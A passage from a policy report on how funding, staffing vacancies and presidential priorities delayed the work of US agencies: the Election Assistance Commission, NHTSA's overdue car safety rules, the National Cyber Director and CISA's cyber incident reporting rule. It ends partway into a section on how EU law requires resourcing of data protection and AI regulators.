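The commission's lack of power was deliberate. Some members of Congress feared that the federal government would take over elections, which states and localities have traditionally run. The National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members are often their states' chief election officials, called for disbanding the commission in 2005 and again in about 2010 and in 2015. Congress had authorized operating money only through fiscal 2005, and some members took this to mean the commission was temporary. It has continued without a current authorization since then.

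The commission had no new standards to enforce until December 2005, so making standards mandatory would not have solved the early problem. State laws also gave the voluntary standards more force over time. In 2005 GAO reported that at least 30 states required machines to meet federal standards, but only 13 required national testing and certification. By July 2025, 41 states required some part of the federal testing program. State officials evidently found federal testing useful even while their association wanted to abolish the agency that ran it.

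The weak mandate matters more for machines already in use. No federal rule makes a county replace old equipment when the commission adopts better guidelines, so a machine bought in a hurry can stay in service until the state or county decides to pay for another.

### Years without enough commissioners

By 2011 the commission had distributed most of its grants and finished much of the research Congress had ordered. Its inspector general had reported continuing problems with its management, information security and high overhead costs. Opponents argued that it had outlived its purpose. House appropriators recommended cutting or eliminating its budget every year from fiscal 2012 to 2018, and for 2014 and 2015 they proposed no funding. The Senate stopped confirming commissioners, and some congressional leaders stopped recommending them.

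The Election Assistance Commission fell to two members in December 2010 and had none a year later. Until new members arrived in January 2015, it could not update its voting system guidelines or appoint a permanent executive director. It adopted its first update in March 2015, almost ten years after the original guidelines, although Congress had created it partly because the Federal Election Commission had let its own standards go out of date.

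Budget cuts do not explain that gap. Congress cut the commission's budget from $13.4 million in 2010 to $8.1 million in 2014, but it still provided about $26 million over fiscal 2012 to 2014, when the commission had no commissioners. Opponents could not get the House's cuts through the Senate or pass a bill to close the commission, but they could leave its seats empty.

A second shortage of commissioners, from March 2018 to February 2019, delayed the next set of guidelines. People involved in the work had suggested that commissioners set the broad principles and staff update the technical details, so that empty seats would matter less. The commission dropped the idea after an internal legal opinion cast doubt on whether the 2002 law allowed it. A full commission can also deadlock, as it did in 2006, when it split 2–2 along party lines over whether to add Arizona's proof-of-citizenship requirement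 to the instructions on the federal registration form.

Foreign interference in the 2016 election revived support for the commission. Its operating budget rose from $8 million in fiscal 2019 to $26.5 million in 2024, and Congress appropriated another $1.47 billion in election grants between fiscal 2018 and 2026. In February 2021 the commissioners adopted a new version of the guidelines, VVSG 2.0.

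The first certification under the 2021 guidelines came in July 2025, 53 months after their adoption. The first under the 2005 guidelines took 38 months, on a smaller budget. The comparison is rough because the newer guidelines required more of manufacturers, but it suggests that a larger budget is not enough by itself to get machines certified quickly. The Election Assistance Commission's *EAC 2025 Annual Report* (2026), however, attributes the certification of two systems that fiscal year to "significant investment" and the dedication of its staff.

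### The commission in 2025 and 2026

Congress gave the commission $22.4 million for its operations in fiscal 2026, plus $1.5 million for NIST's election work. That was about 15% less than the year before but well above President Trump's request of $15.8 million. The commission has 68 positions, more than at any earlier point for which staff figures are available.

In March 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the commission to amend the guidelines. The order called for paper ballots that voters can check and a ban on recording votes in barcodes, except where voters with disabilities need them. It also called for decertifying machines approved under older guidelines. The order also covered proof of citizenship and grant conditions, and lawsuits over it were still pending in September 2026. Commission staff drafted an update to the guidelines and met with the technical committee about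 it.

The commissioners never voted on the update. One resigned in April 2026, and on 9 July the White House dismissed two others by email and let the last one resign. The White House defended the removals and leading Democrats condemned them, according to ABC News' *Trump forces out Election Assistance Commission's final members ahead of the midterms* (2026).

This time the work has continued, and staff can still certify machines under existing guidelines, manage grants and train local officials. Stella (2026) reported in *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* that the commission certified its first open-source system, from VotingWorks, in mid-September after almost two years of testing. Benjamin Hovland, one of the dismissed commissioners, credited a largely intact staff and procedures the commissioners had set up for such a gap.

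Staff cannot accredit a new testing laboratory or make changes to the guidelines, including those Trump ordered. Those changes would require at least three new commissioners, each nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate.

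## Overdue car safety rules at the US road safety agency

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Transportation Department, writes safety standards for new cars, investigates defects and gives states money for road safety. Unlike the Election Assistance Commission, it was already a large agency when Congress gave it new duties, with about 600 staff and a budget of $1.1 billion in fiscal 2021. Laws passed in 2012, 2015 and 2021 required it to write dozens of rules, most with fixed deadlines, and many of the rules are years late.

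### How NHTSA makes a safety rule

NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet its standards, and the agency checks some of them afterwards. A standard therefore needs a test that different laboratories can run on the same car with the same result. According to GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022) and the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026), a rule goes through roughly these steps:

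1. Analysts study crash records to find out how many people a hazard kills or injures.
2. Engineers, often working for a contractor, design a test and run it enough times to show that it gives consistent results.
3. Economists estimate what the rule would cost and how many deaths and injuries it would prevent.
4. Lawyers and engineers draft a proposal. The secretary of transportation reviews it, and so does the White House budget office if the rule is significant.
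5. NHTSA publishes the proposal and takes public comments. A good objection can send the engineers back to the laboratory, and a large change requires a second proposal.
6. NHTSA publishes the final rule, which takes effect at least 30 days later.

In 2012 Congress ordered a side-impact test for child car seats. NHTSA had to write new crash procedures and develop a new dummy to simulate what happens to a child when another vehicle hits the door. It had begun this work before Congress acted, but it published its proposal only in January 2014 and the final rule in 2022, more than seven years after the deadline.

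NHTSA was much faster with its rule on seat belts for long-distance buses. It started the rule in 2009 as part of its own bus safety campaign and had done most of the research by the time Congress ordered it in 2012. NHTSA finished the rule in November 2013, less than five months late.

### The count of finished rules

GAO identified 22 rules that Congress had ordered in the 2012 and 2015 laws. By April 2022 NHTSA had finished six of them, each between five months and nearly six years late. It had published proposals for seven others, begun six without proposing anything, and not begun three. NHTSA also finished all 19 reports to Congress that the same laws ordered, but only two on time.

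In December 2024 the agency gave a more flattering count in NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024):

| Law | Rules ordered | Finished by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 21 | 17 |
| 2015 | 25 | 17 |
| 2021 | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 57 | 38 |

By this count, NHTSA had finished 34 of the 46 rules required by the first two laws, or 74%, compared with GAO's figure of 27% less than three years earlier. Much of the difference arises because GAO left out minor changes and rules that involved no real policy decision. Between the two counts, NHTSA also finished the child seat test, a program to reward whistleblowers, and a standard to keep bus passengers from being thrown through windows. One of the four finished mandates from 2021 required only an early request for comments on seatback strength, not a standard.

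The Congressional Research Service was still using the December 2024 count in March 2026. The 2021 law requires NHTSA to report on its overdue rules at least twice a year, but in February 2026 GAO asked when the next report would appear.

### How much of the delay money explains

GAO asked officials who had worked on five of the ordered rules what had affected the timing. The last column below is a judgment about their answers.

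| Factor | Rules affected, out of five | Would more money have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities of the agency or administration | 4 | No |
| Technical complexity | 3 | Partly, by paying for more testing |
| Staff and other resources | 2 | Yes |
| Time spent in review | 1 | Very little |
| Number of public comments | 1 | Partly, by paying people to answer them |

Five rules is a small sample, and officials may choose their explanations carefully. But people who want a bigger budget have good reason to blame a lack of money, and these officials mentioned resources less often than priorities or complexity.

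One of the two resource cases was a rule requiring manufacturers to notify owners of recalls electronically as well as by mail. Congress ordered it in 2015, the year a recall of Takata airbag parts began. The recall eventually covered tens of millions of vehicles, and the agency's lawyers had to work on both it and the rule. Few people would say the lawyers should have put the rule first, but NHTSA officials also said that the rule had slowed when the agency's priorities changed.

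The rulemaking budget partly supports the explanation that a lack of money delayed the rules. It was $23.8 million in fiscal 2021, 4% less than in 2012 after inflation by GAO's calculation, although the number of rules Congress had ordered had grown a great deal. The 2021 infrastructure law then added $321.7 million a year for the whole agency through fiscal 2026, including $74.5 million a year for the account that pays for vehicle safety work. NHTSA partly credited this money for the 37 final rules it completed in the three years to December 2024, some of which Congress had not ordered.

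The money came at the same time as a change of president, however, and the Biden administration was keener on new safety rules than its predecessor. GAO found that 42 of the 47 rules NHTSA began under President Trump between fall 2017 and fall 2020 were deregulatory. The agency could evidently start many rules on its old budget, but it mostly did not start the ones Congress had ordered.

Leaving out a $140 million transfer for state grants in 2025, NHTSA's fiscal 2026 budget was almost exactly the same as the year before. The administration requested $1.6 billion, 6.8% less than in 2025, and Congress provided $23 million less than the request. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows that the 6.8% fall came entirely from the transfer, which the request did not repeat. Congress had considered larger cuts. In July 2025, consumer groups were fighting a proposal to take back nearly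 $78 million of the infrastructure money, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025).

The requested rulemaking budget fell only slightly, from $21.2 million to $20.8 million. But in the request, the administration told the rulemaking office to "focus on deregulation activities", above all replacing the office's own fuel economy rules. An extra $5 million would probably have gone to that work before any overdue safety rule.

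### Planning, vacancies and the White House

The planning failures that GAO found would have cost little to fix. NHTSA set timetables for reviewing draft rules, but not consistently for the research and drafting that came first. Three of the five rules had no schedule for that earlier stage. One of these, on tire pressure warning systems, was due in December 2017. NHTSA had not formally started the rule by April 2022 and was still doing the research in December 2024.

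GAO recommended schedules for every stage, and NHTSA agreed. As of February 2026, GAO still had no evidence that NHTSA was using them for drafting. A bill introduced in Congress in 2026 would require NHTSA to publish a plan of its rules and research for the next 36 months, and an amended version of the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would require it to schedule its rules properly, according to the advocacy group Kids and Car Safety.

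Schedules would help with some rules more than others, and GAO did not show that rules with schedules had finished sooner. The tire pressure rule is difficult because of the statute itself. Drivers must be able to reset the system after rotating or replacing their tires, but not in a way that stops it detecting a badly underinflated tire, and NHTSA was still working out how to do both. In other cases Congress ordered a standard for technology that was not ready. The 2021 law requires new cars to detect drunk drivers. NHTSA had received more than 18,000 comments on the idea by late 2024, but no car on sale had a system that could do it.

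The agency has also gone long periods without a Senate-confirmed administrator, including all of Trump's first term. Yen and Krisher, in *AP review*, counted at least 13 overdue safety rules in October 2021, when the post had been vacant for more than four years. Steven Cliff then held it for a few months in 2022, and the Senate confirmed the next administrator, Jonathan Morrison, in September 2025. A confirmed administrator might have argued harder for the overdue rules, but acting heads were in charge when NHTSA completed most of the 37 rules it credited to the infrastructure money, so the vacancies can't have been the main obstacle.

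The White House's priorities seem to delay rules more than its reviews do. NHTSA's procedures allow about 20 days for the transportation secretary to review a draft and 30 for the White House budget office. Even if both reviews took several times as long, they would explain only months of a six-year delay. But a president can discourage the agency from starting a rule at all. An order that Trump signed in January 2025 requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for every new one.

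Money was therefore one cause, and probably the main one for some rules, but presidents' priorities explain more of the pattern.

### Whether deadlines work

Congress usually responds to slow agencies by setting more deadlines. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell studied the effect of deadlines using the government's twice-yearly list of rules in progress. They found that deadlines speed up rules only modestly, and argued that deadlines draw staff and money away from work that has none.

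It is hard to measure how much deadlines speed up rules because Congress does not set them at random. Deadlines will look more effective than they are if Congress tends to set them for work an agency has nearly finished, as with bus seat belts, and less effective if it reserves them for agencies it considers slow. Either way, agencies have a poor record of meeting them. A 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that the Environmental Protection Agency had met about 14% of the deadlines in its statutes.

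Congress set deadlines for 19 of the 22 rules GAO examined, so the deadlines did little to help NHTSA decide which to do first. NHTSA told Congress in 2024 that several rules were late because other required rules had taken longer than it expected. It had put off a rule on how long manufacturers must keep safety records in favor of rules with more immediate safety effects. It had also delayed a rule making company executives responsible for what they tell defect investigators, because it already had penalties for false answers. Both choices seem sensible, and they mean that NHTSA, not Congress, set the order of work, much as the Chemical Safety Board decided for itself which duties could wait.

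Other work may also have suffered. Anyone can petition NHTSA to change a standard, and its regulations require a response within 120 days. The Transportation Department's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, found that NHTSA missed that limit for 87.5% of the petitions it received between March 2016 and December 2020. This fits Gersen and O'Connell's argument about diverted effort, but petitions also had a time limit, and the agency was missing most of its limits in those years.

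Congress can also make one deadline depend on another, which allows for research that takes longer than expected. The 2015 law ordered a study of the recorders that store crash data, followed by a rule within two years of the study. NHTSA delivered the study in September 2018, almost two years late, which automatically moved the rule's deadline back by the same amount. It missed the new deadline too. The similar suggestion for voting machines would have protected states that were waiting for someone else's work, whereas NHTSA was waiting for its own study.

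A group that wants an overdue rule can also sue, with the uncertain prospects that any suit over agency delay has.

### Driverless cars and the 2025 staff cuts

The overdue rules mostly concern familiar equipment such as tires, seat belts and headlamps. NHTSA also oversees driver assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. Many of its standards are written for cars with human drivers. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) reported to Congress that it was still researching how to test whether an automated system drives safely. It was trying simulation, augmented reality that mixes virtual and physical objects on a test track, and independent recorders to check the trip data from the car itself.

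The three new rules on automated driving that NHTSA added to its plans in 2025 would adapt old standards for lights, windshield wipers and defrosters, and gear shifts to vehicles without manual controls. This work is necessary because companies should not have to install wiper switches in cars that have no human driver, but none of the rules is about how well the car drives.

NHTSA's most useful tool so far has been its power to demand information from manufacturers, which does not require the long rulemaking process. In 2021 it used this power to order them to report crashes involving both kinds of system. The Trump administration kept the order in April 2025 and amended it for the third time, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. In March 2026 NHTSA proposed to simplify the reporting and continue it for three more years.

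The agency had few people to read the reports even before the 2025 job cuts. GAO (2020) found that the Transportation Department had not fully assessed whether its staff had the skills to oversee automated technologies. In February 2025 Elon Musk's federal cost-cutting team eliminated jobs at NHTSA, which had several open investigations into Musk's company Tesla. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency called the number of cuts "modest". But the cuts included three of the seven people who oversaw the safety of automated vehicles, according to Planetizen's *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (2025), which summarized a *Washington Post* report. It was unclear whether anyone had singled out those three.

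Many more people left through early retirement and similar offers. NHTSA's staff fell 30%, from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, leaving it smaller than when GAO audited it in 2022. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said the department had cut no safety-critical employees. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said the automation office had at one point been down to four people, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

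Congress had not forced these losses. The administration itself requested $223 million for the account that covers vehicle safety, the same as in 2024 and 2025. A legislature can protect an agency's budget without protecting its staff, and engineers who understand automated driving are hard to replace because they can find work at the companies NHTSA regulates.

The department also lacks a comprehensive plan to manage its work on automated vehicles. GAO first asked for one in 2017 and repeated the request in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June letter to Duffy.

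The smaller agency still opened major investigations in 2026. On 3 September, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, a robotaxi that has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met every applicable safety standard. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind that certification, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit is partly about how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to the car. Because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, the cars were already carrying passengers when the audit began.

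Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in November the agency opened a query into 2,895 robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company. Waymo cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing, and Waymo had recalled its software in December 2025 to fix the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA knows of happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said the fix was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions.

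Opening an investigation takes far less work than finishing one. Auditors who sampled 35 of NHTSA's defect investigations from 2018 to 2021 found that 33 missed the agency's own time targets, according to Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA On Failure To Meet Deadlines For Safety Investigations*. The agency now has fewer staff than it did then, and it also has to examine robotaxis without steering wheels.

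## The National Cyber Director and the cyber incident reporting law

The Office of the National Cyber Director began in January 2021 without a steady budget or hundreds of staff, but within about two years it was working much as Congress had intended. NHTSA had both and still fell years behind on its rules. Congress made the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a large agency in the Department of Homeland Security, responsible for carrying out the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The rule that would put the law into effect was still unfinished in November 2026.

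### A director before a budget

The White House abolished its cybersecurity coordinator position in 2018. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel set up by Congress, recommended creating a Senate-confirmed cyber director. That December the government learned that intruders had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, whose software many agencies used to manage their networks. Nearly 18,000 customers received the update, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024).

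Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in the yearly defense authorization act, which became law on 1 January 2021. President Trump had signed that fiscal year's appropriations five days earlier, so they did not fund the office. Congress did not finish the next regular appropriations until March 2022.

President Biden nominated Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, as National Cyber Director in April 2021, and the Senate confirmed him on 17 June. He and an aide soon had only about $250,000 from the White House to work with, MeriTalk reported. The money came from an "unanticipated needs fund", which usually holds $1 million a year for the president to spend on unexpected expenses. At $200,000 a person a year, $250,000 would pay five people for three months.

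Inglis also borrowed staff from other agencies. An agency that borrows staff normally has to repay their salaries, because free labor would let it do more work than Congress had funded. In August 2021 Congress passed a bill letting the cyber director accept staff whose home agencies kept paying them, according to The Record's *House approves new hiring powers for cyber czar, sending bill to Biden*.

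The administration had requested $15 million for fiscal 2022, and House appropriators put the same amount in their bill. But the office got its first appropriation, $21 million, from the infrastructure law that Biden signed on 15 November 2021. A budget record from the Office of Management and Budget (2021) shows the money in the office's account a week later, available only for that fiscal year. Without that law, the office would probably have waited four more months for funding, because it had no previous year's budget for a continuing resolution to extend.

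Twelve days before Biden signed, Inglis told a House committee that the lack of a budget was holding him back. MeriTalk's *Inglis NCD Office Should Have 25 Employees by End of December* reported that he expected to have up to 75 people, the most the law then allowed, by the end of September 2022. In August 2022 the White House published a list of the office's appointments.

### What the months without money cost

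The office had no appropriation for ten and a half months after the law created it, and no director for more than half of that time. In May 2021, a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of gasoline to the southeastern states, and Biden signed his main executive order on cybersecurity. Both happened before Inglis was confirmed, so an earlier budget alone would not have given him a role in either.

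Inglis, the confirmed director, could not hire properly for five months, which may have reduced his influence somewhat. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, already ran cyber policy from the National Security Council and had staff. Inglis arrived later with almost none and had to persuade agencies that were used to dealing with her.

Full funding would not have settled who was in charge, though. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* pointed out that the law gives the director many duties but no independent authority. Those duties consist of advising the president and coordinating other agencies, so the director's power depends mostly on the president.

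The office's first major product was the National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. With five more months of staff time, the office might have published it sooner, but other agencies had to agree to the text, which takes time however many people are drafting. One of the strategy's boldest proposals, to make software companies legally liable for insecure products, needed a new law, which Congress had not passed when Biden left office.

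Two vacancies in the post of National Cyber Director together lasted more than three times as long as Inglis's wait for an appropriation. Inglis left in February 2023, and the Senate did not confirm his successor, Harry Coker, until December. The post was vacant again from January 2025 until the Senate confirmed Sean Cairncross that August.

Biden wanted the Office of the National Cyber Director, and his staff found money for it within weeks, while the Chemical Safety Board, which two presidents did not want, went seven years without funding. The office has also survived a change of party in the White House. MeriTalk's *White House Eyes 29% CISA Workforce Cut* reports that the Trump administration's fiscal 2026 proposal would cut the office's budget by $2 million and keep all its staff. By 2026 the office had a part in the government's testing of AI models.

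### Who must report an attack, and how fast

Until 2022, no single federal law required companies across the economy to report cyberattacks. Some industries had their own reporting rules, but other victims could choose whether to tell the government. In 2023, 1,193 critical infrastructure organizations reported ransomware attacks to the FBI's complaint center, but because reporting was mostly voluntary, nobody knew how many others had been attacked.

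Congress passed the reporting law, often called CIRCIA, in March 2022 as part of that year's government funding act. The law applies to 16 sectors, including energy, water, banking, health care and transportation. Congress set the reporting deadlines and let CISA decide which organizations and incidents to cover.

CISA's draft rule, published in April 2024, would cover any organization in the 16 sectors that is too large to count as a small business, as well as organizations of any size in listed categories, such as hospitals, communications providers and certain defense contractors. CISA estimated the total at about 316,000 organizations. About 72,000 of these are defense contractors and subcontractors that already report to the Defense Department, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

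Under the draft, an organization would report an incident that did any of the following:

- caused a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems
- seriously affected the safety or resilience of its operations
- disrupted its business or its delivery of goods and services
- gave someone unauthorized access through a supplier, such as a cloud company

An organization covered by the reporting law would have to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. If it paid a ransom, it would have to report the payment within 24 hours.

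The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for pharmacies and hospitals, shows how the reporting deadlines would work. Intruders got into its systems nine days before they launched the ransomware. If nobody at the company noticed them during that time, the 72 hours would have started only once the ransomware was launched, and at the latest when it began disrupting payments. The company would have had to report the $22 million ransom within a day of paying it.

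CISA could subpoena an organization it thought had failed to report, and could refer the case to the Justice Department. In return, the law protects the reports from public records requests and restricts their use as evidence in enforcement, but these protections do not cover the facts of the incident itself.

### What CISA must do with the reports

CISA must collect the reports, keep them secure and analyze them for the methods attackers used and the defenses that failed. It must then promptly warn other organizations about what it learns, without naming the victims. Any federal agency that receives an incident report must pass it to CISA within 24 hours. CISA must also look for ways to spare companies from reporting the same incident to several agencies.

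GAO counted 59 requirements in the act for the Department of Homeland Security. Thirteen were due by March 2024, and the department completed them all. One was a trial program that scans the internet for weaknesses that ransomware gangs commonly use and warns the owners of the affected systems. In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 warnings to 1,248 organizations, and its later scans suggested that owners had dealt with 852 of the weaknesses. Two reports to Congress were late, one by eight months. Officials blamed long reviews within the government.

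The other 46 requirements, 78% of the total, depend on the final rule and include nearly everything in the law that would help future victims.

CISA expected the rule to cost $2.6 billion over 11 years and to produce about 25,000 reports a year from 2026, according to SecurityWeek. The draft in the Federal Register (2024) put the government's share at about $1.2 billion, with industry paying the rest. Jaikaran (2024), in *CIRCIA*, a Congressional Research Service brief, compared the total with an estimate that cybercrime would cost the United States more than $450 billion in 2024. At about $240 million a year, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one part in 1,900 of those losses. However, nobody has shown how much loss the reports would prevent, and much cybercrime has nothing to do with critical infrastructure.

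In early 2024 CISA requested $116 million for the incident reporting program for fiscal 2025, close to the draft rule's estimate of the government's average yearly cost. Congress had funded the program's start in fiscal 2023, but it funded fiscal 2025 with a continuing resolution, which made a large increase unlikely. The program has no appropriation of its own, so it is hard to tell how much of the requested money it received.

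Agency officials told GAO in 2024 that they did not have enough staff or technology to handle the reports. They chose to build the technology first, including a portal for receiving reports, and planned to hire staff between June and October 2024, closer to when they expected reports to arrive. Agencies were still sharing reports by hand, and the officials wanted to automate this but said their budget had no money for it. Hiring late made sense as long as the rule came out on schedule and the agency could still hire.

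### Four dates for one rule

| Target | Set by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Draft rule by 15 March 2024 | 2022 law | Published 4 April 2024 |
| Final rule by early October 2025 | 2022 law, 18 months after the draft | Missed |
| Final rule in May 2026 | Government's agenda of August 2025 | Missed |
| Final rule in September 2026 | Government's agenda of July 2026 | Sent to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 |

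GAO treated the draft as on time because CISA submitted it for publication in March. The first serious delay came when the final rule moved from October 2025 to May 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported. A lack of money does not explain this delay well. Many of the comments on the draft asked CISA to cover fewer organizations, demand less paperwork and fit the rule to existing reporting requirements, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). A new administration that was trying to reduce regulation also took office halfway between the draft and the deadline. Staff losses in 2025 probably slowed the work too, but it is hard to say by how much.

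In February 2026 CISA reopened discussion of its draft reporting rule. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, linked this to industry's response to the draft. CISA scheduled public meetings from 9 March to 2 April but had to cancel them when the department's appropriations lapsed. In a notice quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026), CISA warned that the lapses would probably delay the final rule as well.

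CISA held the meetings in June, about three months late, and its target for finalizing the rule slipped by four months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The lack of money had a direct but brief effect. But CISA had already taken comments for three months in 2024, and it chose to spend more time on an already late rule by holding the meetings.

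CISA's town halls may have changed the rule. The lawyers Fein, Skeath and Leslie thought the town halls offered clues to how CISA would settle the main disputes (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). In September Cairncross, the cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). The White House has not published the text. In October, Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* noted that such reviews have often taken only a few weeks and advised companies to ask for meetings quickly.

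On 10 November the incident reporting rule was still under review, 13 months after the deadline in the law, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. On 9 November CISA had introduced a more detailed form for those agencies and for anyone reporting voluntarily, but it did not say whether companies would use the same form under the new rule.

Environmental groups sued the Chemical Safety Board to make it issue its reporting rule. The cyber incident reporting rule has fewer obvious plaintiffs, because the companies that follow the rulemaking most closely are the ones that would have to report, and most of the people the rule would help don't know it until they are attacked.

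### CISA after the 2025 cuts

CISA lost about a third of its staff from the start of 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The published figures mix budgeted positions with people actually at work:

| Figure | Number |
|---|---|
| Positions funded before the cuts | 3,732 |
| Positions in the fiscal 2026 request | 2,649 |
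| People employed, June 2026 | about 2,200 |
| Department's staffing target, June 2026 | about 2,800 |
| Positions in the fiscal 2027 request | 2,865 |

Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1,000 positions* (2025) gave the first two numbers and reported that the 2026 request would cut CISA's budget by nearly $500 million. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that the White House has kept asking for deeper cuts than Congress has made.

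The president's fiscal 2027 budget summary listed a $707 million cut to CISA, but ASIS International, an association of security professionals, pointed out that the budget's appendix listed a cut of only about $360 million. In its own detailed request, CISA proposed cutting $386 million and 867 positions, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The positions would come from a total of 3,732, the same number as before the earlier staff cuts, which suggests that most of the lost staff had left positions that were still on the books.

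If the employment figure in Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* is right, the 2027 request would pay for about 650 more people than CISA employed in June, so the agency could hire even with the proposed cut. In September 2026 its acting director, Nick Andersen, was preparing to hire roughly 250 people to rebuild core teams, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). That would still leave CISA about 350 people short of the department's target.

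CISA is short of staff in 2026 because the administration cut its workforce faster than Congress cut its funding, not because of a lack of appropriations. The same thing happened at NHTSA. The administration now has to replace some of the people who left CISA.

The shortage will matter most once reports start to arrive. If an analyst spent one working day on each of 25,000 reports, the work would occupy about 114 people full time, nearly half as many as CISA plans to hire for all its core teams. It might take fewer people, since many reports will be routine, software can sort them, and a narrower rule would produce fewer reports. But in 2024, when CISA was larger, officials already thought they had too few people for this work. If CISA can't analyze the reports it collects, companies will bear the cost of reporting, and CISA won't be able to use the reports to warn later victims.

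### Whether the agency had strayed

The administration says it is returning CISA to its core mission of defending networks. Its 2027 budget request targets work on election security, misinformation and outside engagement, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026). Some Republicans in Congress have a related complaint. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, objects to the agency's efforts under President Biden to influence which posts social media companies removed, including some about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

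The censorship accusation has some merit. CISA did pass reports of false election posts to social media companies, and such reports from a federal agency put some pressure on the companies even without orders. Under Biden, CISA said it had never run a censorship program and had ended its work on misinformation. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the people suing over the government's contacts with the companies lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the contacts were lawful.

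A source told Axios that the president had a more personal reason. The source said the agency's name reminds the president of its former director, Chris Krebs, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election.

The cuts went well beyond elections and misinformation. CISA lost its red team, the people who attack the government's networks to find weaknesses, and the administration dismissed staff who worked on incident response and continuous monitoring, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security*. Some returned under a court order and then went on paid leave. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information on attacks, told Roll Call that CISA was issuing fewer alerts because of lower "staffing and dollars". Responding to incidents and warning others about them are core work that the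 2022 law assigns to CISA. The administration's argument supports closing the misinformation programs, which CISA said it had already ended, but not these cuts.

### Money without legal authority

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has the reverse problem, because its legal authority keeps running out. The act, which shares the abbreviation CISA with the agency, protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or with each other. It expired at the end of September 2025. Since then Congress has renewed it only for short periods in funding bills, most recently to 11 December 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An appropriation can keep an ordinary program going after its authorization expires, but it can't give a company immunity from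 a lawsuit, so the protection ends as soon as the act lapses. A long-term renewal has support from both parties and the Trump administration, but Paul has blocked it because he wants an amendment barring the government from pressing companies to restrict speech. In November, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) described a push to put a ten-year renewal into the yearly defense bill. Daniel had not seen much change in how companies share information, but he thought the uncertainty might be discouraging new ones from starting. On 8 December, three days before the act was due to lapse again, House leaders released a stopgap bill that would extend it, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

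## Data protection and AI authorities in the European Union

Two European Union laws require governments to fund their regulators adequately, whereas the American laws in the earlier cases created duties and left funding for later. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs the use of personal information. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for artificial intelligence. Both rely mostly on regulators in the 27 member states.

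### A duty that national budgets must pay for

An EU regulation becomes law in every member state without a vote in any national parliament. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, set the duties, and each state must pay to carry them out. American authorizing committees depend on appropriators in much the same way, but the EU depends on appropriators in 27 countries.

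Article 52(4) of the GDPR requires each member state to give its data protection authority "the human, technical and financial resources, premises and infrastructure necessary" to do its work effectively. Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires "adequate technical, financial and human resources" for national AI authorities, along with enough permanent staff who understand AI. Under the Act, states must report on those resources to the European Commission, the EU's executive, every two years.

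Neither law gives a figure or a formula, so a government can usually claim to have complied. If the Commission disagrees, it can act in stages:

1. It sends the government a formal letter.
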